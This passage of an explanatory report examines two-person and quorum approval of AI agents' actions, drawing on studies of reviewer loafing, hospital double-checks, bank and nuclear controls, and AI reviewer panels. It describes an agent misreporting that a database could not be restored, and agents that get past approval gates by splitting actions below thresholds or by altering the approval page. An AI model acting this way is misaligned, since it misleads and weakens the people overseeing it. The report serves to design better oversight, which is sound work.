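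Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference, because the inspectors had nothing else to do. In an earlier chemical-plant experiment that she reviews, participants had several tasks at once, and second checkers did substantially less checking when they could see a reliable partner's results, but not when the results were hidden. Pairs found more defects than individuals in both versions. An engineer who approves deletions between other jobs is in much the same position as the chemical-plant participants, while someone whose only duty that hour is to review requests is more like the image inspectors.

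She also describes a study in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had checked it. When the first reader had been highly reliable, the second spent less time and missed more errors, but this did not happen when the first reader had been less reliable. The storage engineer's good reputation could therefore make the security analyst less careful, and more likely to miss a problem when the engineer has an unusual lapse.

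Pairs in these experiments had an advantage that many approval rules don't provide, because Cymek counted a target as found if either inspector marked it. The equivalent for agent actions is a rule under which any refusal blocks the action. A 2-of-2 rule works this way if both reviewers answer, but a plain 2-of-3 rule lets two approvals override a refusal.

Results from real mammography screening are less clear. Some studies have found that two radiologists reading each X-ray detect slightly more cancers than one. Others have found no gain, or a gain that came with many more false alarms.

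### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, often for drugs that can do serious harm at the wrong dose. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug, dose and patient from the original records without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives away part of the answer, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you check it?" The second nurse may then see what they expect to see.

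An approval request can prime a reviewer in the same way. If the security analyst is told "old logs, not needed, storage has approved", they start from someone else's conclusion. To check independently, the analyst would start from the list of files and the dates they cover, and look up whether anyone needed the files.

There is little good evidence that double-checking medicines reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found only 13 relevant studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they had separated independent from primed checks.

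The largest set of observations comes from a children's hospital in Sydney. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards while they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent second check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. Only 36 of the 3,563, or 1 per cent, received it. Another 3,296 received a primed check, and the remaining 231 received an incomplete check or none.

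The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without. These rates include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of the errors would not have hurt anyone. After allowing for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, with a margin of uncertainty from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The result is consistent with a modest benefit, but shows no sign of the tenfold reduction that the 2-of-2 calculation predicts.

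The observations can't show whether independent checks work, because nurses hardly ever did them. But over 90 per cent of doses had two signatures, which shows that a control can appear to be in full operation when the useful part, the independent check, is missing.

For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to get a second check, and they asked for one on 416. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, a statistically significant difference. Almost all of these checks were primed too. People may check more carefully when they have a reason to want the check, and less experienced nurses did ask more often. But nurses also asked more often when they were not doing two things at once, so part of the difference may come from calmer conditions that the statistical adjustment didn't fully account for.

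A second check took the checking nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital that came to about 133 nurse-hours a day, or A$2.7 million a year.

Interviews and observations elsewhere help explain why nurses don't do the independent check. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". Staff had too little time and too few colleagues, and some thought checking familiar medicines was pointless. One nurse asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the barriers, also lists frequent interruptions and crowded workplaces. A reviewer who has approved the same monthly log clean-up eleven times will probably reason as that nurse did.

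The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, agrees in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the systematic review exposes a lack of good studies, but doesn't accept this as a reason to give up independent checks for selected drugs. That is fair, since a lack of evidence that a check works is different from evidence that it doesn't, and most of the studies never established whether the checks were independent. But the argument is much weaker for a hospital whose second checks are nearly all primed.

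Simulations offer some support. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, reports that double-checking made nurses more likely to identify errors. Researchers planted mistakes in a simulated case, and 7 of 21 pairs told to double-check caught them, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to use a single check. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the mistakes, and the size of the benefit is very uncertain because the trial had so few pairs.

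In a trial in six French emergency departments, doctors met three times a day to present their cases briefly to a colleague, who gave feedback. The trial compared periods with and without these meetings and covered 1,680 patients. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, the meetings significantly reduced adverse events, mainly near misses.

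This was a primed check by the hospital definition, because the second doctor heard the first one's account. It seems to have worked anyway, perhaps because the second doctor was there to comment on the case and had no form to countersign. So independence may not be essential if the second person has time to think and is expected to contribute something. Approval software with only "approve" and "refuse" buttons requires much less of reviewers than the French doctors gave each other.

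### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when reviewers face many requests, most of them harmless. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) use the term for users who click "approve" by reflex because they see too many prompts. They assume the problem exists and propose a design to address it, but don't measure how often users behave this way.

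People who monitor automatic systems tend to check less than they should, which psychologists call complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable, and that it affects experts as well as novices. In one study it reviews, people noticed more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the work by hand.

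The other is the low-prevalence effect, in which people who rarely find what they are looking for become more likely to miss it. It is a serious concern in breast screening, where only 3 to 5 of every 1,000 cases involve cancer. Harmful requests from a good agent might be about as rare. If these effects carry over, reviewers will miss a larger share of harmful requests as agents improve and make fewer of them.

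Fatigue is hard to see in approval records. Even a competent reviewer can have an approval rate high enough that it might worry a company. Suppose again that 1 request in 100 is harmful, and that a competent reviewer approves 95 per cent of the harmless requests and 10 per cent of the harmful ones. The reviewer's overall approval rate is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10, or just over 94 per cent. Somebody who refused 6 per cent of requests at random would have about the same approval rate but would catch only 6 per cent of the harmful ones, instead of 90 per cent. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests, which looks almost the same as approving everything.

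The time a reviewer spends is more informative, at least when it is very short, because nobody can read a list of 90 files in four seconds. A long time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the request open while doing something else. Cymek and colleagues used a better measure in their chemical plant study. They recorded whether participants had opened both readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Approval software could record whether a reviewer opened the file list and the register of investigations, though this wouldn't show that the reviewer understood them.

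The number of requests limits how carefully one person can review each of them. If a proper check takes 6.4 minutes, as it did for the Sydney nurses, one person can do 75 in an eight-hour day with no breaks and no other work. A reviewer with 200 requests would have less than two and a half minutes for each. A company that runs several agents can reach that number quickly. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, one way such systems can fail is that human oversight becomes saturated before anyone can intervene.

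Adding reviewers to each panel can increase reviewer fatigue. Going from one reviewer to three triples the number of reviews, so if the pool of reviewers stays the same size, each person gets three times as many requests. The extra fatigue could outweigh the benefit of the extra opinions.

### Remedies for careless approval

Each remedy in the table addresses a different cause of careless approval. The evidence for the first three comes from experiments on tasks other than approving agent actions. Airports use the fourth. The case for the last three is mainly theoretical.

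| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reviewers feedback on their own performance | Leaving the work to a colleague | Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation |
| Hiding earlier answers until each reviewer has voted | Relying on the first reviewer | Laboratory experiments, with mixed results |
| Asking about specific dangers | Forgetting to check for a known hazard | A simulation with nurses |
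| Planting test requests | Expecting every request to be harmless | Practice in baggage screening |
| Limiting requests per reviewer | Having too little time to check | Workload arithmetic |
| Recording what reviewers open and for how long | Approving without reading | Similar records made loafing visible in experiments |
| Requiring a written reason | Approving without forming a judgement | Reasoning only |

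Individual feedback has the best support. Besides the 2018 experiments, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* compared people who worked alone, people who had a partner, and people who had a partner but knew their individual performance would be tracked and reported back to them. Those with a partner and no tracking checked significantly less than both other groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Expecting the feedback made the difference. Such feedback is easy to arrange, but it isn't clear that the effect would last for months in an ordinary job.

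The experimenters also knew which diagnoses were wrong. A company usually doesn't know which approvals were wrong, so it might instead report what it can count, such as response times, which would reward reviewers for approving faster. Feedback on whether they opened the relevant evidence would be safer. Feedback on planted requests would be better still, because the company knows the right answers to those.

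The chemical-plant and document studies suggest that hiding earlier answers has a real benefit. The image-search experiments suggest a small benefit or none, since pairs found about 70 per cent of the targets in the last quarter when the marks were hidden and 67 per cent when they were visible. The jury experiments also gave some reason to hide earlier votes. A company that does so can still get the benefit that the French doctors got from talking if reviewers record a first answer separately, discuss the request and then vote. This also records who had doubts before a confident colleague spoke.

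The agent's explanation can also influence reviewers. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use the term "algorithmic loafing" for people who follow a machine's recommendation because they are reluctant to analyse it. In the full-disk example, the approval page could show the agent's argument for deleting the files only after the reviewer has looked at the exact command and the list of files. Reviewers still need the explanation, since it may contain the mistaken assumption.

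Specific questions can make reviewers much more likely to catch the dangers they name. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for errors, including medicine meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15 per cent of these wrong-patient errors when the checklist did not tell them to verify the patient's identity, and 80 per cent when it did. For the access logs, the page could ask "Does any investigation or legal hold cover these dates?" (A legal hold is an order to keep records that a dispute or investigation may need.) A general question such as "Is this safe?" would not prompt anyone to ring the records officer. But a checklist doesn't help with dangers its author didn't think of, and reviewers may click through a long one without reading it carefully.

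Planted requests can keep reviewers alert as well as measure their error rates. Airport screening systems do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, so that screeners see threats more often. If a panel receives 1,000 real requests, 10 of them harmful, adding 42 planted harmful requests would raise the harmful share from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, but each member would have 42 more requests to review. The planted requests have to vary. If they all involve deleting a database called "production", reviewers will learn to look only for that word.

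A company can reduce the number of requests reviewers see without leaving the others to wait. In the tiers described earlier and in the design that Huang and Zhou propose, reviewers see only the actions that fixed rules neither block nor approve. If the rules approve 800 of the 990 harmless requests in the example and none of the harmful ones, reviewers see 200 requests instead of 1,000, and 1 in 20 is harmful instead of 1 in 100. But the rules may also approve some harmful requests, which no reviewer would then see.

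None of these remedies deals well with collusion. The nurses, students and doctors in these studies had no reason to want a mistake to go through. Two reviewers who want the logs deleted can open every file, spend ten minutes on the page and pass every planted test, because they only need to approve the one real request they care about. Rotating the duty, as NIST suggests, and choosing approvers from different departments are more relevant to collusion than making reviewers more attentive.

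Written reasons are useful only if somebody could check them. A reviewer can type "Approved, no concerns" in two seconds and will soon do it out of habit. A reason such as "I asked the legal team this morning and they need nothing from before June" includes a source and a date. A reviewer who hadn't asked would have to lie in writing, and an investigator could discover the lie with one phone call.

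## Two-person controls in finance and security

Banks, armed forces and computer security teams required a second person for dangerous actions long before AI agents existed. Their rules depend on the person who proposes an action working at human speed, fearing punishment and being able to explain the request. An agent differs on all three points, so it may need different rules from those that work well in a bank.

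### A bank payment

In a typical bank, a clerk (the maker) enters the payee, account number and amount, and the software stores the payment without sending it. A second employee (the checker) compares the entry with the original instruction, such as a customer's order, and releases the payment. The software blocks makers from releasing their own payments, and large sums usually need a third person. Some banks make the checker retype the amount from the original document, which is an independent check in the hospital sense. A checker who only reads the maker's screen is primed by the maker's entry.

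The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards that most national regulators follow, set out the general principle in *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) that banks need to separate duties and should not give staff conflicting responsibilities. The framework doesn't prescribe two people for each payment, so each bank decides in its own policy which payments need a second or third person.

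### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

US Air Force Instruction 91-104 describes a "two-person concept" meant to prevent any one person from launching a nuclear weapon, by accident or on purpose. When a launch order reaches the crew of a Minuteman missile, two officers must agree that it is valid. They compare a code in the order with a sealed code from a safe that has two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. They then turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre has to do the same, so a launch takes four keys.

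On US submarines, some keys are in a safe that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order. An execution gate similarly withholds the means to carry out an action from the agent that requests it.

The Air Force also requires both people to know the task and be able to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. Few approval policies for agents include a condition like this. EP-QUORUM, for instance, checks that a reviewer has the listed role, but not that they can understand a delete command.

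Nuclear launch officers check that a launch order is genuine. They do not judge whether the launch is a good idea, and nobody has to agree with the US president's decision to order it. Major Harold Hering lost his Air Force career after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Reviewers of an AI agent's request usually know that the request is genuine and have to decide whether the action is wise. The nuclear two-person rule is therefore a good model for building an approval gate, but it provides almost no evidence about reviewers' judgement.

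### Access to sensitive systems and model weights

Computer security teams use two-person rules for administrators whose permissions let them do great damage. NIST's dual authorization control is the usual standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes "quorum-based access" in its *Foundational Security Practices*. Two or more administrators must cooperate on security-critical tasks, which the Forum expects to reduce both malicious acts and careless mistakes.

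AI companies apply such rules to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In a May 2025 security report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. One approval is enough, which is a threshold of one in the terms used for agents, and the permission expires automatically.

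Anthropic adopted the rule under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stricter security requirements for more capable models. The relevant standard required access controls and as little access to model weights as possible, but did not name two-party control. Anthropic chose that method itself, and its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes it as a best practice established by other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026.

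The 2025 standard made only a limited claim about two-party control as a defence against dishonest staff. It covered insiders with no access to systems that process weights, but excluded those who had standing access or could request temporary access, and these are the people who use the two-party procedure. Anthropic claims that the control helps mainly against stolen accounts. The company also expects misuse to be easier to spot when fewer people have access at any moment.

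The second party approves access for a period, and the employee decides how to use it. To limit the damage if an employee misuses that access, Anthropic also restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control that needs no reviewer. The weights are so large that copying them out at the restricted speed would take a long time, and Anthropic hopes to notice the theft before it is complete. A company could limit its operations agent similarly, for example by capping how many gigabytes it can delete in an hour.

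### Citibank, August 2020

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. In August 2020 Revlon authorised interest payments of $7.8 million. According to Eurofenix's *A Black Swan Event* (2021), Citibank instead paid off the whole loan, about $894 million, which was not due until 2023.

Judge Jesse Furman explained how three people came to approve the payment in his February 2021 opinion, after a trial over the money. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for another one, and Citibank's software could handle the exchange only if staff entered it as a repayment of the entire loan. To keep the principal (the sum originally lent) from leaving the bank, staff had to fill in three fields to redirect it to an internal account, called a wash account. The maker filled in only the field labelled "principal".

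The maker and the checker worked for a contractor in India, and the final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that the one field was enough, although the bank's own manual required all three fields. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount, and they were expecting some money to leave as interest.

Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $393 million, but others kept about $500 million. Judge Furman ruled that they could, because New York law sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a real debt if the creditor had no reason to suspect a mistake. He thought it would have been close to irrational for the lenders to believe that such a sophisticated bank had made an error of this size. The bank's reputation for careful controls had helped convince the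 lenders that the payment was deliberate.

An appeal court reversed the ruling in September 2022, nearly a year after hearing the case, as described in Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), an article hosted by Citibank's lawyers. By then Revlon was bankrupt, and Citibank had also filed a claim against it. The bank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, 28 months after the transfers, according to the case listing in Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

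Catching the error required someone to check what the payment would do. A screen showing the total about to leave the bank would have displayed more than 100 times the authorised amount. A fourth approver with the same belief would not have helped, nor would a phone call to the maker, who would have given the same wrong answer in good faith.

The same thing could happen with the full disk. Suppose the agent's delete command has an "archive" setting that copies the logs elsewhere before erasing them, but only if two other settings are on, and nobody knows about that condition. All three reviewers could read the exact command, check its hash and unknowingly approve the loss of the logs. The approval page should therefore show the expected result as well as the command, for example "90 files erased, 0 files copied". Software can often work out the result with a trial run that changes nothing.

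### Bybit, February 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept some of its customers' money in a multi-signature wallet, an account whose software releases funds only after at least k of its n designated signers have signed. The signers used a web page from a supplier called Safe to see what they were signing.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took cryptocurrency worth $1.46 billion from Bybit. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the attackers had altered Safe's page so that the malicious transaction looked legitimate to the people signing it. Bybit says that the Lazarus Group, which researchers link to the North Korean state, carried out the attack after compromising a Safe developer's credentials.

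Bybit has an interest in blaming its supplier, Safe, and it hired the two firms that investigated, Sygnia and Verichains. But Safe accepted their findings, according to DL News. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit and no flaw in Safe's smart contracts, the programs that count the signatures and release the money. So the equivalent of the execution gate seems to have worked correctly. It received enough valid signatures for one exact transaction and carried it out.

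On the day of the theft, Bybit moved most of its remaining funds out of wallets managed through Safe. It covered customers' losses, partly with borrowed money, and stayed in business. In April 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69 per cent of the stolen money was still traceable, about 28 per cent was not, and about 4 per cent was frozen.

Binding each approval to an exact action doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the signatures are bound to the action the attacker chose. More signers don't help much either if they all review the transaction on the same page. At least one needs to read it with different software, on a device the attacker is unlikely to control as well.

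An operations agent that manages all the company's servers may also manage the one that hosts the approval page, and so be able to change the page. Even without intending to deceive anyone, the agent could install a faulty update that makes the page show yesterday's file list beside today's command. The approval system should run on machines that the agent can't administer, and the records officer's device should generate the file list from the command itself.

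### Barings, 1995

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader of its Singapore subsidiary, was authorised to carry out low-risk trades that exploited small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. Instead, he made large unauthorised bets on Japanese share and bond prices and hid the losses in a secret account.

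Nick Leeson could hide his trading losses at Barings because he also ran the back office, which processes the paperwork for trades. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the cumulative loss was more than £20 million at the end of 1993 and more than £200 million a year later (Hansard, 1995). It had reached £827 million by the time Barings collapsed in late February 1995. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

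The Board of Banking Supervision published its official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*, in July 1995. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's summary, the bank's controls failed almost totally because people had not done their jobs properly, and the complexity of the trades had little to do with it. One of the inquiry's five lessons for managers was that clear separation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system.

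Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in August 1994 and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not act on this. His losses at that date were between £20 million and £200 million. Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million, so it could probably have survived if a separate back office had exposed the losses that autumn.

Barings lacked an independent check in London as well as a second person in Singapore. The London office sent the money that covered Leeson's losses, and nobody there independently checked whether his requests were valid. Managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients, but did not ask why those clients had put up only about £31 million as security. People at Barings could have refused the requests, but they kept paying. The case is strong evidence for having somebody other than the trader keep the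 records, but weaker evidence that a second signature on each transfer would have saved the bank.

The inquiry also had incomplete evidence. Legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore, Leeson declined to cooperate, and his solicitors called the inquiry's conclusions inaccurate in various respects. The inquiry could not establish his motives or whether he acted alone. He later pleaded guilty to fraud charges in Singapore, where a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

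An agent that carries out actions and also writes the only account of them is in Leeson's position. A company that asks its operations agent to delete files and then report which ones it deleted has combined the front- and back-office roles.

### What changes when an agent makes the request

The table sets out the main differences.

| | Person as initiator | Agent as initiator | Does the control carry over? |
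|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and speed | One person's working day limits both | Can send requests day and night, from many copies at once | Only if the company caps the requests |
| Fear of punishment | Can lose a job or go to prison | Has no job or liberty to lose | For the approvers, but not for the initiator |
| Questioning | Knows the background and has to stand by the answer | Answers at once, but may give a wrong account of what it did | Partly |
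| Shared training and tools | Colleagues share software and habits | Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes | The weakness does, and it may get worse |
| Accountability | The maker, the checker and their employer | Whoever gave the task, the approvers and the company | Only if the policy names a person |

Two-person access to weights and launch keys is practical partly because people rarely need it. Suppose a company runs ten agents around the clock, and each makes one high-risk request every ten minutes, for a total of 1,440 requests a day. If each request needs two approvals and each check takes 6.4 minutes, as in the Sydney hospital, the company would need 39 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Banks do handle large volumes with makers and checkers. They can hire checkers in proportion to makers because each maker can prepare only so many payments in a day, whereas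 a company can double its number of agents in an afternoon.

Agents can also get around an approval limit by splitting a large action into smaller ones. Bank employees commit fraud this way when they split a large payment into several that each fall just below the sum that needs a second signature. An agent might do it without bad intent. If deleting 30 days of logs needs two approvals and deleting 29 days needs none, an agent that has failed to get approval may try a smaller deletion, succeed, and repeat it. The approval gate should add up what an agent has done over a period rather than judge each request alone.

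A clerk who may be dismissed for a bad payment has a reason to double-check it, so the checker mostly sees payments that somebody has already tried to get right. An agent checks its work only as far as its training and instructions lead it to. A company that replaces the clerk with an agent and keeps one human checker may therefore lose much of the care that the clerk used to take.

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that government agencies should treat AI models much like staff with security clearance. It contends that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from that of a human insider. The paper recommends adapting existing measures such as evaluation before deployment and continuous monitoring. The comparison is useful for deciding what an agent may access, since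 a stolen file is lost whether a person or a model took it, but less useful for deterrence, because dismissal and prosecution have no obvious equivalent for a model.

Fear of punishment does not always deter people. Nick Leeson hid losses at Barings for more than two years despite the risk of prison, and each new loss probably gave him another reason to keep hiding the earlier ones. An AI agent has no salary, debts or career, so it lacks some common motives for fraud. But it can follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, whereas a bank clerk would probably find them odd.

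Reviewers can question an agent more easily than a colleague in some respects, because it answers at 3 a.m. and doesn't take offence. But its answers can be unreliable. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly said that a database could not be restored. A person can also be wrong, or lie, as Leeson did to London for years, but a person usually remembers the work and knows that a false answer may have consequences. Reviewers should use an agent's answers to decide where to look, and then check for themselves. If the agent says that nobody needs the access logs, the records officer should ask which register it consulted and open that register.

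Every approver of the Citibank payment and the Bybit transfer was human, and both failures happened because the approvers shared training and tools. At Citibank, one team misunderstood three fields in its banking software. If an AI agent misunderstands a delete command, the error may affect every company that uses the same model. Human reviewers offer some protection, provided they don't learn how the command works by asking the agent.

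Accountability needs the most deliberate change. By entering a payment, a maker vouches that they prepared it and think it is right. If an agent prepares it, nobody has vouched for it, and an approver may be blamed for details they had no practical way to check. The inquiry found that Leeson nominally reported to several managers and that nobody took responsibility for his activities throughout 1994. An agent that takes tasks from four teams can easily end up in the same position. For each agent, the policy should name one person who is responsible for its requests.

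### How far to rely on the human model

Deterrence is the best reason to copy the older controls, but it depends on how the approver is chosen. Suppose 1 employee in 1,000 would help with a theft. If the software assigns the approver at random, a dishonest maker gets a willing approver 0.1 per cent of the time. If the maker can choose from 50 colleagues and knows them well, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Random assignment makes sense for agents too, because an agent that could choose its reviewers could send its requests to whoever approved fastest, without needing an accomplice.

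The ability to trace a decision to the people involved carries over well to AI agent approvals. Citibank's procedure didn't prevent the mistaken payment, but it left a record of who entered, checked and approved it and what each of them believed. That record helped the bank prove in court that the payment was a mistake. Recording who approved an agent's action would be useful in the same way, even if nobody can get a reliable explanation from the agent.

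The long use of two-person rules is weaker evidence that they work than it seems. Banks and armed forces have kept these rules for decades, through many changes of technology, and would probably have dropped them if they were useless or too burdensome. They have also learned practical lessons, such as how to separate keys and when to require a third person. But the payments that checkers stop rarely become public, so outsiders can't tell how many errors the rule prevents or misses. The absence of any known unauthorised nuclear launch is reassuring, but it reflects many safeguards besides the second officer, and perhaps very few attempts.

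The evidence is weakest for error detection. The experiments on pairs of reviewers gave mixed results, and at Citibank three people all missed the error. One failure is little evidence of how often such checks fail, since Citibank's staff must have handled a great many payments correctly, but it does show that every reviewer can be wrong for the same reason. The case for using two-person approval to stop theft is fairly strong, but a company that expects it to catch an agent's honest mistakes should test whether it does.

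The effort and delay that approval adds depend mostly on how often people need it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that strict security at an AI laboratory would make researchers wait for permission to run some experiments or use certain tools, greatly slowing the cycle of trying something and learning from it. The essay offers no measurements, but the prediction is plausible for work that consists of hundreds of small trials. Anthropic's temporary permissions avoid some of the waiting, because one approval covers everything the employee does until it expires.

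Giving an agent temporary permission may be acceptable for reading customer records to answer a day's complaints. It would be hard to justify for deleting logs, because the company rarely loses anything by waiting an hour for two people to look at the list of files.

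## Using AI models as reviewers

The company in the earlier example, with ten busy agents, needed 39 people to properly check each of its 1,440 daily requests twice. Organisations consider using AI models as reviewers because they can answer such requests in seconds, for a few cents each, and don't get tired. It is harder to establish whether a model detects the problems that matter, and whether a second model detects any that the first one missed.

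### Speed and volume

OpenAI and Anthropic already let a model answer a coding agent's permission requests, which would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and needs approval for anything outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the AI reviewer, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three.

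Frequent interruptions also weaken control, because users look for ways to avoid them. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users turn the sandbox off, and others approve in advance every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of active users of its command-line tool had written advance approvals by June 2026, many of them just as broad.

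Both products use a single AI reviewer, and most of the requests it reviews are routine. Semantic Quorum Assurance (He and Yu) uses a panel of models and is meant for more dangerous changes to a company's systems.

### How a panel of models votes

In He and Yu's design, the agent submits the exact change it wants, the conditions that must still hold afterwards (for example, that a usable backup exists) and, as evidence, a record of the readings it took, its tools' output and its reasons. The control software calculates the risk score and picks two, four or seven models, favouring those with a good track record and a mixture of model families and roles. The execution gate later repeats this selection, so an attacker who controls the vote-collecting software can't substitute a more lenient panel. If no combination of models is diverse enough, the software refuses or escalates the request.

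Each model runs in its own container, without a network connection, and gets a read-only copy of the data its role allows. It returns a vote, a reason and a confidence score, and the software then destroys the container. No model has a password or tool that would let it carry out the change. The votes expire if the relevant part of the system changes before the action runs.

Language models frequently misstate how sure they are, as Reid and colleagues note, so their confidence scores need correction. A method by He and Yu adjusts each score using the model's past results. If a model has been right only 80 per cent of the time when it claimed to be 99 per cent sure, its vote at that confidence should count for about 0.8. Suppose four reviewers have equal weight and the threshold is 2.5. Three approvals at 0.9 add up to 2.7 and pass, while three at 0.7 add up to 2.1 and fail. The corrections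 can go out of date without warning when providers update their models.

AI reviewers also depend on the information they receive. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. In the full-disk example, it would be most useful to give reviewers the register of investigations and legal holds. If the leak investigation is too confidential to appear there, seven models could all approve the deletion, as the storage engineer would, because they wouldn't know about the investigation.

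### He and Yu's experiment

He and Yu tested the design on 500 invented scenarios. Of these, 180 involved Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers), 160 databases, and 160 access rights and network security. Fixed rules classified 310 as safe, 150 as unsafe and 40 as ambiguous, and both authors checked the labels.

He and Yu used 100 scenarios to set the reviewers' weights, correct the confidence scores and estimate correlations, and kept 400 for the test. The main results exclude the 30 ambiguous test scenarios, leaving 250 safe and 120 unsafe ones. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, they ran each scenario five times, so the main results cover 1,850 trials.

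The mixed panels used two leading general-purpose models from different companies, a compact model, and a locally hosted coding model. He and Yu compared these panels with fixed rules, self-review by the proposing model, and panels in which every reviewer was the same compact model.

| Reviewer | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, reviewing its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
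| Panel from one model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about 2 of the 600 unsafe trials and refused about 39 of the 1,250 safe ones. The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk requests to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. A review cost about half a cent for a low-risk request and 8 cents for a high-risk one. The $5 of a person's time assumed in the earlier cost example would pay for about 60 high-risk reviews.

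### Which parts of the design mattered

He and Yu then removed one part of the design at a time.

| Change to the mixed panel | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| All reviewers' confidence treated alike | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| No vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No diversity | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| One model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |

Specialised roles made a large difference. Each role in this system gives the reviewer instructions and access to a particular set of data, so some of the benefit may come from reviewers seeing different evidence. That would fit the earlier advice to give human reviewers different sources of information.

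The "no diversity" result is puzzling because it is much better than the results for generic roles or a single model family. One possible explanation is that He and Yu dropped the diversity requirement but the selected panels were still fairly mixed. These comparisons are too preliminary to give much weight to the ranking of the parts.

In the stress test described earlier, the mixed panel's rate of wrong approvals rose to 2.6 per cent when the correlation between reviewers' errors was 0.75, and to 8.4 per cent when errors were fully correlated. The panel's actual rate was 0.3 per cent, which falls between the simulated rates for correlations of 0 and 0.25. The single-family panel's actual rate was 21.0 per cent, which matches its simulated rate under full correlation, so the seven copies of one model seem to have acted much like a single reviewer.

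### Reasons to doubt the 0.3 per cent

Both authors work at OpenKedge, and the panel is part of OpenKedge's control system. They wrote the labelling rules and the reviewers' instructions, and they generated the scenarios from templates. Of the unsafe scenarios, 96 follow patterns from public incidents, but none of the scenarios comes from a company's real stream of changes.

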